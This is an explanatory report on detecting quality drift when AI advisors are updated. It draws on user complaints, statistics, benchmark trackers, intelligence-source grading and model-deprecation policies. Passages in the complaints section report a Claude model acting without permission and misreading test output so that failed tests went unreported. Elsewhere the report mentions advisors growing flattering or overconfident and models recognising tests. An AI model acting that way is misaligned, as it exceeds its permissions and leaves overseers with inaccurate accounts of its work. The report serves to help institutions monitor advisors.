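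TechYes also cites a Rolling Stone report about people who said their loved ones believed they had "awakened" ChatGPT, which was supporting their religious delusions. Some of these cases predated the April update. The relatives noticed a problem that the users apparently did not, though the report can't show how common this is.

For the same reason, people may not notice when an advisor becomes more confident. An advisor that stops expressing doubt is more pleasant to use, and users have no cause to complain until they act on a wrong answer.

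### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

Users also suspect declines that are hard to confirm. They often accuse providers of launching a strong model, collecting good reviews, and then quietly weakening it to save money. GPT-6 Astra faced this accusation within days of its release in September 2026.

The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) that early praise for GPT-6 Astra had given way to complaints that the model had lost intelligence. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was routing their requests to weaker models. Users in other countries also had trouble connecting. 快科技 blamed a shortage of computing power but offered no measurements to support this.

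OpenAI confirmed part of the complaints on September 12. According to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), Tibo, the product lead for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, said that his team had worked with some users and fixed three faults:

- Some skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) that people had written for earlier models were triggering too often or preventing Astra from checking its own work.
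- An optional experiment in managing the model's context could make it stop too early or reply to old messages. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some misconfigured engines were causing a measurable loss of quality in the small part of the traffic that passed through them.

So some users had noticed a real problem, but the faults didn't match the accusation well. Skills written for older models would have caused trouble from Astra's first day, rather than a decline after launch. The other two faults were an experiment and a mistake, and nothing in Tibo's account suggests an attempt to save money.

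财闻 does not report any response from Tibo to the claim about weaker models. It also doesn't say how much quality the misconfigured engines lost, or when the loss began, so it's unclear how many of the complaints were due to the three faults. On September 15, OpenAI released another update to the app. Some users told 快科技 that it helped but didn't fully solve the problem. There may have been more faults, or users may have stayed suspicious after the faults were fixed.

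AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* argues that after Anthropic withdrew its length limit in April, users still felt Opus 4.7 had been weakened. The evidence is thin, since one of its examples is a post with 1,582 views. But AIScroll also found that Anthropic's status page listed elevated errors for the model on four days in May. Users may have mistaken failed requests for worse judgment.

快科技 recommended a web page meant to show whether a user is getting the real Astra. The page sets three random challenges, and the user pastes in the model's replies. The test relies on models' tendency to favor certain numbers when asked for random ones. It might expose a substitute model, but it doesn't test judgment. 快科技 also gives no error rate, so a user who already suspects a substitution can't tell whether an odd result confirms it.

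### How much a complaint proves

快科技 says that complaints of this kind follow every major release within days. If so, the complaints alone are weak evidence of a fault. Suppose 30% of releases have a serious fault, and a wave of complaints follows 95% of the faulty releases and 80% of the sound ones. A wave would then raise the probability of a fault only from 30% to 34%. More specific complaints can be stronger evidence. Suppose reports that the model is replying to old messages follow 20% of faulty releases but only 1% of sound ones. Such reports would raise the probability from 30% to 90%.

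Specific complaints are therefore more useful. After less than a week with Astra, the newsletter Creator Economy reported that it often explained how to do a task instead of doing it and didn't reliably follow the author's skills. OpenAI did find a fault involving skills, but Tibo described a different symptom, in which skills triggered too often.

The user's point of comparison also matters. The software developer Armin Ronacher let Astra run a large programming project for 35 hours, using around 4 billion tokens, and got nothing of value. He saw behavior he wasn't used to from Sol and earlier OpenAI models, and then ran into the same problems in his regular programming. His account is useful to anyone deciding whether to switch to Astra, but a comparison with older models can't show that Astra became worse after its launch.

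The timing of complaints can rule out the accusation that a company weakened its model after release. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected complaints about Claude Fable 5.1 from September 1 and 2, the day of its release and the day after, when Anthropic had hardly had time to weaken it. One user wrote that the model kept acting without permission. He guessed that he was just having a bad day, but then noted that it was happening across several projects and machines.

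Another user in the same collection described a fault that others could check. He wrote that since Opus 4.8, Claude would run a set of tests and search the results for the word "PASS", which made it miss four that had failed. The AI Downside also quotes people who were delighted with Fable, and warns that launch-week discussions over-represent annoyed users.

### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

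Users often spend their first days with a new model admiring what it can do that the old one could not. They take longer to find the new model's weaknesses, which stand out more once its successes have become routine. Praise for Astra turned into complaints within a week. This pattern alone could have caused the change, but so could a fault that appeared a few days after launch.

People also give harder work to an advisor they have come to trust. Suppose the advisor succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If 20% of a user's tasks are hard at first, she will see it succeed 82% of the time. If that share later rises to 60%, she will see its success rate fall to 66%, although the advisor is as good as before.

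Users also have bad days by chance. If an advisor is right 90% of the time, someone who asks it 20 unrelated questions a day will get at least five wrong answers on about 4% of days. Among a million such users, that will happen to about 43,000 on any given day. If one in a hundred of them posts about it, there will be about 430 complaints that day about a model that hasn't changed.

Those posts then affect how other people interpret their own results. A user who might have ignored a poor answer and asked again now counts it as further proof, because she has read that the model is getting worse. A thousand complaints that influenced one another are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

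None of the accounts of the 2026 complaints measures how much these causes contributed, but a user can distinguish them from a real decline by rerunning last month's prompts. The new answers should be worse than last month's if the advisor has declined, but just as good if she has only become less impressed or her tasks have become harder.

### What public trackers can see

Several websites make this comparison for everyone by rerunning tests on a schedule. One of the best known is Marginlab's tracker for Claude Code, which Marginlab started in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying that it has no affiliation with the developers of leading models.

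*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day and combines the results by week and month. It runs them in Claude Code, so it could in principle catch faults in the product layer that a test through the API would miss. Because it always uses the latest release of Claude Code, a drop in the score could come from the model or from an update to the program, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

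The next table shows how small a change in pass rate can be detected with 50 tasks a day, assuming that Claude Code passes about half of them and that each period is compared with an earlier one of equal length.

| Period | Tasks | Margin of error for the pass rate (points) | Smallest drop reliably detected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | ±14 | 28 |
| Week | 350 | ±5 | 11 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | ±2.5 | 5 |

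The tracker can do somewhat better by repeating the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, but a single day's result is still almost useless for detecting a shift. Anthropic's length limit, which cut the score on one evaluation by 3% in April 2026, was in place for four days. The tracker would have run about 200 tasks in that time, and chance alone typically moves a score based on that many tasks by about 3.5 points.

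qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, drew attention to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. If this means four percentage points, and the earlier period was equally long, *z* is about 2.2, so a drop or rise that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That makes a real decline plausible. But a tracker that checks daily, weekly and monthly results has many chances to find something significant. And if the figure means 4% of the previous score, the drop is only about 2 points, which is well within the noise.

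The way a tracker presents its data can make random variation look like a real change. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown plots daily pass rates like share prices, with yesterday's rate as the opening price and today's as the close. Each day also has a 90% confidence interval, which helps show the uncertainty. But about one in ten such intervals misses the true rate, so over 95 days and two products, about 19 of the 190 intervals would miss it even if neither product had changed.

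AI Stupid Level combines three sets of tests into one score, with coding counting for 50% and reasoning and tool use for 25% each. It records the exact version of the tests behind every score, so that a change in the tests isn't mistaken for a change in the model. But when one set of results is missing or too old, the site recalculates the score from the others. For example, a model that gets 80 for coding, 60 for reasoning and 70 for tool use has a combined score of 72.5. If the reasoning result drops out, the score rises to 76.7. The site marks such scores as partial, but someone who looks only at the number would see a 4-point improvement.

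LLM Weather Report's *About & Methodology* describes a tracker that takes the opposite approach to Marginlab's. It sends single questions to the model through the API, without tools or earlier conversation, so that any change in the score comes from the model rather than the software around it. This tracker would have missed all three Claude Code faults of 2026.

These trackers mostly cover programming and reasoning problems. An advisor could become more flattering or more overconfident without its scores falling. Leaderboards where people vote on pairs of answers are no substitute, because a model wins fewer votes when stronger rivals join, even if its own answers stay the same.

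### What one person can do

People can keep a small test of their own. The programmer ezyang (2025) describes one based on the work of Carlini, who wrote nearly 100 tests from situations he had encountered while using models as assistants. ezyang builds the test from tasks that a model fails at the first attempt. This is a good way to see whether new models are improving, but a test for decline needs mostly questions that the advisor currently gets right.

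Twenty questions are manageable. They should resemble what she actually asks, and she needs to know the answers from a source other than the advisor, such as a tax question that her accountant has already settled. A few can be pressure cases paired with neutral versions, like the ones from the benefits office. She should keep the questions off the public internet.

A user can test an advisor for drift by asking each question five times, in a new conversation each time and with memory switched off, because an advisor that remembers the last test might repeat its earlier answer. One wrong answer means little, since an advisor with a 90% chance of getting a question right will still fail at least once in five tries 41% of the time. If it goes from five right answers to none, the user has good reason to look more closely.

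She also saves every reply with its date, model name and reasoning setting. She has to start before anything seems wrong, because the old version may be gone by the time she wants to compare the two.

For advice that isn't simply right or wrong, she can compare the replies blind. For each of the 20 questions, a friend picks one old and one new reply at random, removes the dates, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. She chooses the better reply in each pair before the friend reveals which version wrote it. If the two versions are equally good, one of them will win 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 4% of the time.

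This comparison is likely to catch only large changes. If the old version really gives the better reply to four questions in five, she has about an 80% chance of reaching 15. If it does so for three in five, her chance is 13%. It also helps to run a null test first, comparing two batches of replies from the old version.

A user comparing unlabeled replies from the old and new versions may recognize the new one by its style, for example if it uses more headings. She can check for this by guessing which reply is newer before she learns the answer. If she is usually right, the comparison wasn't really blind, and her opinion of the update may have influenced her choices.

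If the old replies still seem better, she can send a few of the pairs to the provider, with the prompts, dates and settings. OpenAI's engineers found the Codex faults by working with users, and a prompt that used to get a good answer gives engineers something to reproduce.

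## How do intelligence services judge whether a source is still reliable?

Intelligence services have long depended on sources that they can't inspect and may change without warning. An informant may start inventing reports for money, or an agent may be captured by the enemy and keep sending messages. Many services use the Admiralty Code to record how much they trust a source. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. AI advisors raise a similar problem, and the code's history shows which parts of that problem a grading system can solve.

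### A letter for the source, a number for the report

Each report gets two characters. A letter rates the source and a number rates what the report claims. *STANAG 2511*, a NATO standard from January 2003 that newer doctrine has replaced, defines the letters by the source's past performance:

| Letter | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
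| B | Usually reliable | The source has succeeded before, but some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source occasionally and has some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has never used the source before |

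The numbers depend on how the report fits with other information:

| Number | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | The source may not be independent, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | The claim lacks confirmation but fits the target's known behavior |
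| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behavior |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behavior |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is available to compare the claim with |

An F means that the source has no track record. It is not a bad grade, since a new source may turn out to be excellent.

The standard requires raters to consider the letter and the number independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is rated B2. If the same source reports something that cannot be checked against existing knowledge, the rating is B6. Raters who base the number on the letter will mark a trusted source's errors as probably true and may discount accurate reports from unreliable sources.

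The code has two weaknesses when a source's reliability changes. First, the letters all describe the past, but their definitions set no limit on how old a track record may be and no conditions for cancelling it. An agent who earned an A two years ago keeps it until someone reconsiders. Second, a report that conflicts with what the service already believes gets a 4 or a 5, so the first accurate report of a change will often look doubtful. Users' first complaints about Claude in August 2025 would have rated poorly on this scale because they conflicted with Anthropic's own evaluations.

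### How raters use the code

In practice, raters seldom keep the two judgments apart. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the ratings, 87% were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Because about three quarters of the rated reports had the same grade, the ratings did little to help a reader choose among them.

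Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot" because it signals that a report is valuable without making the rater seem overconfident or uncritical. People who rate an AI advisor may be similarly drawn to a safe rating like "mostly reliable".

In a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' letter about 15% of the time and with the instructors' number about half the time. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

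Samet then tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the codes. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded 12 others because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may make officers look more consistent than they are.

In one task, the captains saw only a report's letter or only its number, and estimated how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten treated the letter and the number as unrelated, as the Army's manual said they should. The other 27 expected an A source to send reports rated 1, a B source to send reports rated 2, and so on. In a final questionnaire, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly make the two judgments independently.

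The captains also estimated the probability that a report was true for each combination of letter and number. On average, they gave A1 96%, B2 81%, C3 60% and E5 14%. One step down the number scale lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, while one step down the letter scale lowered it by about 7. They gave about 75% to a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1), but only about 38% to an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5).

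The captains largely agreed on the order of the codes but not on what they meant. For example, one captain took "fairly reliable" (C) to mean a probability of 40%, and another took it to mean 80%. Someone who receives a C rating therefore can't tell whether the sender thinks the source is more likely to be right or wrong.

A later summary of Samet's research reports that individual officers also contradicted themselves. It compares the probabilities they assigned with their answers when asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. An officer who chose the camp in an A3 report over the camp in a C1 report, for example, should also have given A3 the higher probability. By this measure, a third of cases were ambiguous or inconsistent. Samet's Army report does not include this figure. It describes each officer's numerical interpretations as relatively consistent and finds the wide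 variation between officers. Both can be true, because a person may repeat his answers to one kind of question and still contradict them when the question takes another form.

Samet thought the rule of independence was both hard to follow and wrong in principle. When nothing else is known about a report, the best estimate of its truth is the source's track record, so the letter and the number should tend to agree. Keeping them separate is still useful, because if the number rests only on other evidence, a reader can combine it with the letter without counting the source's reputation twice.

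### Do mixed ratings confuse people?

Readers of a code such as A5 or E1 must reconcile a letter and a number that conflict. In 2023, Mandel and three colleagues reported two experiments, with 57 analysts in total, in which people who judged the same code twice were less consistent on codes like these than on codes whose letter and number agreed, such as A1.

Researchers funded by Canada's defense department later ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. They suspected that the earlier result came from its scoring rule, which tended to give smaller errors to judgments near either end of the scale, where people usually put A1 and E5. Their own rule had a mild bias in the opposite direction. With that rule, both groups were most consistent on codes whose letter and number partly agreed, such as A3, and the analysts were least consistent on codes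 whose letter and number fully agreed. The team found a similar pattern when it rescored the 2023 data.

Each rule favored a different kind of code, so neither result is conclusive. A fairer comparison uses codes whose average ratings are about equally extreme. In the 2023 data, analysts were more consistent when they judged C3 again than when they judged E1 again, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance. It remains unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent.

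In the larger test, the analysts rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy the information was, but E1 above A5 when asked how likely it was to be accurate. The word "trustworthy" apparently made them think of the source even though the question was about the information. An institution that asks its staff whether an advisor's answers are trustworthy may therefore learn more about the advisor's reputation than about the answers. Asking how likely an answer is to be correct is safer, and in the test, ratings of likely accuracy also predicted most consistently whether people would use the information. The public answered much as the analysts did, so professional experience doesn't seem to remove these habits.

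### Proposed repairs

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019), Irwin and Mandel argued that codes like this one hide how subjective the judgments behind them are. Two people can agree on "usually reliable" without noticing that they mean different things. Irwin and Mandel proposed that analysts give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collect it, and reevaluate it periodically as new information arrives. They also listed questions for analysts to consider when evaluating a report. In later work, they suggested having several people judge the same information and combining their answers.

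Samet had proposed something similar in 1975. The service would give each report a single probability of being true, based on everything known about the report. It would separately keep a measured, continuously revised record of each source's reliability. For sources it used often, it might keep one record for each category of information.

Separate records would have helped the hypothetical benefits office that tested two versions of its advisor. On average, the captains associated an A with a probability of 86%, a B with 73% and a C with 57%. By that measure, the update took the advisor from an A (87% right) to a C (57%) on questions where a caseworker pushed for the wrong answer. But its score over all questions rose from 84% to 85%, so a single rating for all questions would have stayed at A.

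Measuring a track record requires establishing which reports were right, which is often difficult in intelligence work. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee attempted this in 1951 by reviewing 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions from the previous four years. The committee classified 25 as proved correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect". Its success rate would be 92% if all eight eventually proved right and 69% if they all proved wrong.

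Even these figures overstated the committee's accuracy, because the review covered only forecasts the committee had made and so left out its failures to foresee the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950. The reviewers also admitted that some assessments were vague enough to fit several outcomes. But the review did show where the committee was weak, since all three incorrect assessments involved China.

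Because accuracy is hard to establish, US intelligence agencies mostly grade how well an analysis is done. Riehle, a former US intelligence officer, explains that a central group of evaluators scores a sample of reports from 0 to 3 on standards such as clear argument and proper description of sources. Accuracy is also an official standard, but the evaluators don't score it. An institution that grades an advisor's answers only on clarity and reasoning would likewise miss answers that are well argued but wrong.

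### The missing security checks

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied countries to organize sabotage. Each radio operator had a security check, an agreed peculiarity in his messages, such as a deliberate mistake at a fixed position. If the Germans captured him and made him transmit, he could warn London by leaving the check out.

German counterintelligence arrested the Dutch radio operator Huub Lauwers in March 1942 and ordered him to keep transmitting. He agreed but left out his security check, trusting London to notice, and misled his captors about what the check was. SOE kept treating him as a free man and told him where the next agent would land, and the Germans were waiting there. They did the same with the radios of other captured agents until late 1943. Through the operation, known as the Englandspiel ("England game"),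 the Germans captured around 50 agents and killed most of them.

SOE's officers had an innocent explanation for a missing check. Operators worked in haste and fear, and free ones sometimes forgot it. Poor reception also garbled messages. How much a missing check proves depends on how often this happens. Suppose a free operator leaves the check out of 20% of his messages, a captured one always leaves it out, and London starts with a 5% suspicion that its man is a prisoner. After *k* messages in a row without the check, the probability that he is a prisoner is

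$$P = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 21% after one message, 57% after two and 87% after three. London could reasonably have excused one omission but not a long run of them. The calculation assumes that a free operator's lapses are unrelated, so a habitually careless operator would be harder to tell from a prisoner. SOE could have found out by asking a personal question that only a free agent would answer in the agreed way.

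The absence of ordinary mistakes was another warning sign. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, wrote in his memoir that agents in other countries regularly made coding errors that left messages unreadable, but the Dutch agents almost never did. He found this suspicious for people supposedly working in constant danger, but his warnings did not stop the flights.

Two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland that November. By then the Germans had used a captured radio to tell London that the two were working for the Gestapo. London believed the message, and when the two men got to Britain, the authorities locked them up, even though they could have exposed the compromised source.

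### Doubts that did not reach the users

The main case of failed re-checking in recent decades is Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. From early 2000, US intelligence received his claims that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons factories. The presidential commission on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction investigated the case and published its report in March 2005.

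German intelligence questioned Curveball and passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him. The Germans did not give the Americans direct access to him, and the commission found that the agency had not tried to establish whether he was truthful. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies nevertheless stated with high confidence in a joint assessment that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities, relying almost entirely on Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

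Some intelligence officers already doubted Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 came away worried about his reliability. In the fall of 2002, a German intelligence officer warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. Over the following months, CIA officers argued about him, and analysts whose conclusions depended on his reports defended him. The division chief said he had alerted the CIA's leaders, but George Tenet, the agency's director, said he had not heard of such serious doubts. The commission concluded that nobody told Powell about the doubts.

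Other sources seemed to confirm the story. One was an Iraqi defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. But the agency didn't withdraw his earlier report, and his claim appeared in both the October assessment and Powell's speech.

The CIA did not question Curveball directly until 2004, and withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

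### Lessons for grading an AI advisor

A new version of an advisor resembles a new source with a reference from an old one. Grading it F would throw away useful evidence, because some traits, such as the preference for elite graduates in Facchini's study, persist from one version to the next. But giving it the old version's grade in full would credit it with answers that it never gave. A compromise is to count the old record at a discount:

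$$\hat{r} = \frac{w\,s_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{new}}}{w\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers someone has checked for each version, *s* is how many of them were right, and *w* is the weight of the old record, from 0 to 1. Suppose the old version got 90 of 100 checked answers right and the new one has got 21 of 30 right so far. Counting the old record in full gives an estimated reliability of 85%, and ignoring it gives 70%. With *w* at 0.2, the estimate is 78%.

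Choosing *w* requires judgment. It should be lower for a new model than for a small change to the system prompt, and an institution can base it on how far scores moved in earlier updates. Whatever its value, the new answers soon outweigh the old ones. After 300 checks with 210 right (70%), the discounted estimate is 71%.

The letter and the number also measure different things about an AI advisor. An advisor that is right 95% of the time deserves a high letter grade, but a caseworker who is about to refuse a family's claim needs to know whether this particular answer is wrong. She can find out by looking up the rule the advisor relied on. Asking the advisor whether it is sure adds little, since the answer comes from the same source. A detailed answer still needs confirmation, because Curveball's false reports were also detailed.

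Most of the captains could not judge a report without thinking of its source, so hiding the source may help. A colleague checking a sample of the advisor's answers could see them mixed with answers written by staff, without knowing which are which. The advisor's reputation would then affect her judgments less.

Known-answer questions, described in earlier sections, serve the same purpose for an advisor as the security check did for Lauwers, and they have the same weakness. People can usually find an innocent explanation for a failure, such as chance or an awkwardly worded question, just as OpenAI had reasons to overrule its testers' unease about GPT-4o. The benefits office therefore set its limit on failures before the test.

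Marks's observation also has a parallel in AI advisors. If a new version suddenly gets every test question right, including those that experienced staff find difficult, the reason may be that the test leaked.

Agreement between two AI models is weaker confirmation than it seems. Suppose two advisors each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if shared training makes the second advisor give the same answer as the first on half of the questions, both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 12%, so when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time. If they always give the same answer, that answer is right 80% of the time, the same as for one advisor alone.

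*STANAG 2511* allows a rating of 1 only when the report certainly comes from a different source. Two models trained on much of the same text would not meet that requirement, so their agreement could support a 2 at most. Two products from different companies may run on the same model, in which case a second opinion comes from the same source, like another report from Curveball. A statute, a bank record or a person with firsthand knowledge is better confirmation, as long as the person didn't get the answer from an AI model.

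The Curveball case also shows that a warning has to reach the people who use the information. If a provider tells its API customers about a fault, an institution's technical staff may not pass the warning on to caseworkers, who then go on using the advisor. Advice given before the warning can also remain in files and influence later decisions, as the defector's report did. The institution can find and recheck that advice only if it recorded which version gave which answer.

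### Where the comparison fails

An intelligence service can rarely test a human source, because it doesn't know the answers to most of the questions it asks, and a source who notices a test may take offense or change his behavior. The Joint Intelligence Committee had only 36 assessments to review after four years, and it couldn't yet judge eight of them. An institution can ask an AI advisor thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, and can ask the old version the same questions while it is still available. It can record that the advisor got 17 of 30 pressure cases right on a given date, rather than assign a vague letter, so anyone who reads the record can see how much evidence there is.

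Such a record still has gaps. Known-answer questions don't cover every judgment people want advice on, and some models recognize tests. For forecasts and disputed questions, an institution has the same trouble the committee had in deciding what counts as correct.

The Germans who ran the Englandspiel worked hard to make the messages convincing enough to deceive London. In the documented cases of AI drift, nobody except dishonest resellers was trying to fool the users, so simple checks should work better on an AI advisor than they did on captured agents.

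Informants and AI advisors differ most in how failures spread. A service with 20 informants in different places will seldom lose all of them in one week, and those who remain reliable can help expose the one who has changed. An update to an AI advisor can change its answers at once for every caseworker in every office that uses it. If they all get the same wrong answer, comparing answers with a colleague won't reveal the mistake. Some faults spread less evenly, as when Anthropic's routing error affected only part of Claude's traffic, but users can't count on that.

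The same uniformity has an advantage, because a fault that one office finds in a shared advisor probably affects the other offices too, whereas a service that catches one informant lying learns little about its other informants. If twenty offices use the same version and settings, each can test the advisor on a different set of 50 questions, and together they can pool the results into a 1,000-question test.

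## What should an institution do when its advisor is updated?

An institution can compare two versions of its advisor, or return to the old one, only while both are available, and the provider decides how long that is. The hypothetical benefits office could test its new version thoroughly because the old one was still running. If the provider had replaced the old version overnight, the office could not have compared the two or switched back.

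### How much time providers give

OpenAI lists each planned shutdown with the date it gave notice, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* does the same for Claude. The dates for Gemini come from Google's release notes and, for November and December 2026, from the copy of those notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

| Provider | Promised notice for standard models | Notice given recently | Requests after retirement |
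|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 6 months for GPT-5 and o3; 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 to 62 days for each of seven models since December 2025 | Fail |
| Google | None stated | 29 days for gemini-2.5-pro; 14 days for gemini-4-argon; none in the release notes for gemini-3.7-flash | Fail, or go to another model |

What happens to requests, shown in the last column, matters as much as the notice. When requests fail, staff find out at once and someone has to choose a replacement. When Google redirects them, answers keep coming from a model the institution may not have tested. Redirection is convenient for a casual chatbot, but a visible failure is safer for an advisor whose answers feed into decisions.

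Google can also redirect requests to a different model soon after a reassurance or a launch. On September 18, 2026, it told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". Six weeks later it deprecated two of them, and on December 1 it began sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash. It released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model and will redirect requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. Google says existing software will keep working because the two models use the same request format, but the advice that software gives caseworkers can still change.

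The dates also depend on where an institution buys access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed gemini-3.7-flash as a supported model on November 16, more than five weeks after Google redirected that name for developers. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but advises customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

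Version drift can occur between model retirements even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic promises a fixed model, but that promise doesn't cover routing or safety filters. According to OpenAI documentation that Facchini found, the company's infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model.

Notice policies don't cover every case. Anthropic's Fable models, for example, were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. An institution that can't stop work for three weeks needs a second advisor it has already tested, or staff who can do the work without an advisor.

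### Before the update

The institution should use a snapshot where the provider offers one, and list every place it uses the model. A forgotten spreadsheet tool may still depend on a version the provider is about to shut down. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key (the code that identifies an application), which helps locate such tools. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model information that software can request, so a program can check it daily.

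For every answer, the institution should save:

- the model name it requested, the name that came back and any server fingerprint
- the date, the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the tools available
- the documents that the product retrieved for the question
- the case or decision that the answer contributed to

The last item costs little to record at the time and is very hard to reconstruct later.

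Some settings will not carry over to the new version. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. An office that ran its old advisor at a low temperature may be unable to do the same with the new one. It should ask each test question several times to see how much the new answers vary.

An institution should keep its test questions and prompts in its own files. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and the prompts customers stored with it. Customers who kept a regression test only in that dashboard had to move it to another tool or lose it. Badagi and colleagues recommend keeping every version of a prompt, as programmers do with code, and retesting prompts whenever the model changes.

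The institution also has to decide in advance what result would block the switch. A rule that blocks a new version only when it is statistically significantly worse favors the update, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. The institution can instead require evidence that the new version is not much worse. For example, the benefits office could require that the 90% confidence interval rule out a drop of more than 2 percentage points.

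The new version gained 5 points on the 200 archived cases, with an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points, so it passes on those cases. It gained 6 points on the 50 matched pairs, but the interval runs from a drop of 2.6 to a gain of 14.6, so the office can't yet rule out a harmful drop and needs more pairs. The new version also exceeded the separate hard limit for the pressure cases.

A blocking rule also has to cover what happens if the old version becomes unavailable before an acceptable replacement exists. The benefits office might keep the new version for routine questions and have an experienced colleague review any claim on which a caseworker has already taken a position. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks' statistical models, gives similar advice. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should explain the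 model's limitations to the people concerned and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

Testing should start when a likely successor comes out, without waiting for the retirement notice. Google released gemini-3.8-flash on September 2, 2026, 90 days before it redirected gemini-2.5-pro requests to it. A customer who waited for the announcement had 29 days. Customers couldn't have known in September which model Google would choose, but they could have tested the obvious candidates. The extra time is especially valuable if the test includes forecasts, since a forecast about an appeal that takes four months to decide can't be scored in time for a choice due in 60 days.

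### During the switch

The safest first step is to run both versions on live questions while caseworkers see only the old version's answers. People then need to grade only the questions where the versions disagree, since the others don't affect the comparison.

Suppose the office sends 1,000 live questions to both versions and they disagree on 100. Graders who don't know which version wrote which answer find the new one right on 55, the old one right on 35 and both wrong on 10. The new version is ahead by 20 answers, or 2 percentage points, and *z* is 20 / √90, or about 2.1. Grading these 100 questions gives the same comparison as grading all 1,000. It can't show how accurate either version is, because the 900 shared answers may also contain errors, or how caseworkers would respond to the new version's answers.

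The next step is to let a small share of caseworkers use the new version. It is better to assign it by caseworker than by question, so that nobody has to deal with two advisors at once. The office should choose these caseworkers at random, because volunteers may be unusually forgiving or unusually good at spotting mistakes.

How long this trial has to last depends on how rare the errors are. If the new version makes a severe error in one answer out of 200, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* answers is

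$$1 - 0.995^n$$

If 1 in 200 of the new version's answers contains a severe error, the chance of seeing at least one is 39% in 100 answers and 95% in 600. An office that sends 5% of its 2,000 weekly questions to the new version collects 100 answers a week and needs six weeks to reach 600. It should expect about three severe errors in that time, compared with 60 if it had sent every question to the new version from the first day. The trial helps only if someone checks every answer in it, because otherwise the office could miss the errors.

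Six weeks fits within Anthropic's 60 days and leaves 18 days for everything else. In the two weeks that Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon, the same trial would produce 200 answers, with a 63% chance of seeing a severe error. An office with so little time has to move more cases or accept more uncertainty.

The institution should change one thing at a time. A new model often works better with a revised prompt, but if both change at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused a new kind of mistake. The institution can test the new model with the old prompt first, then with the revised prompt, and save the results of each test.

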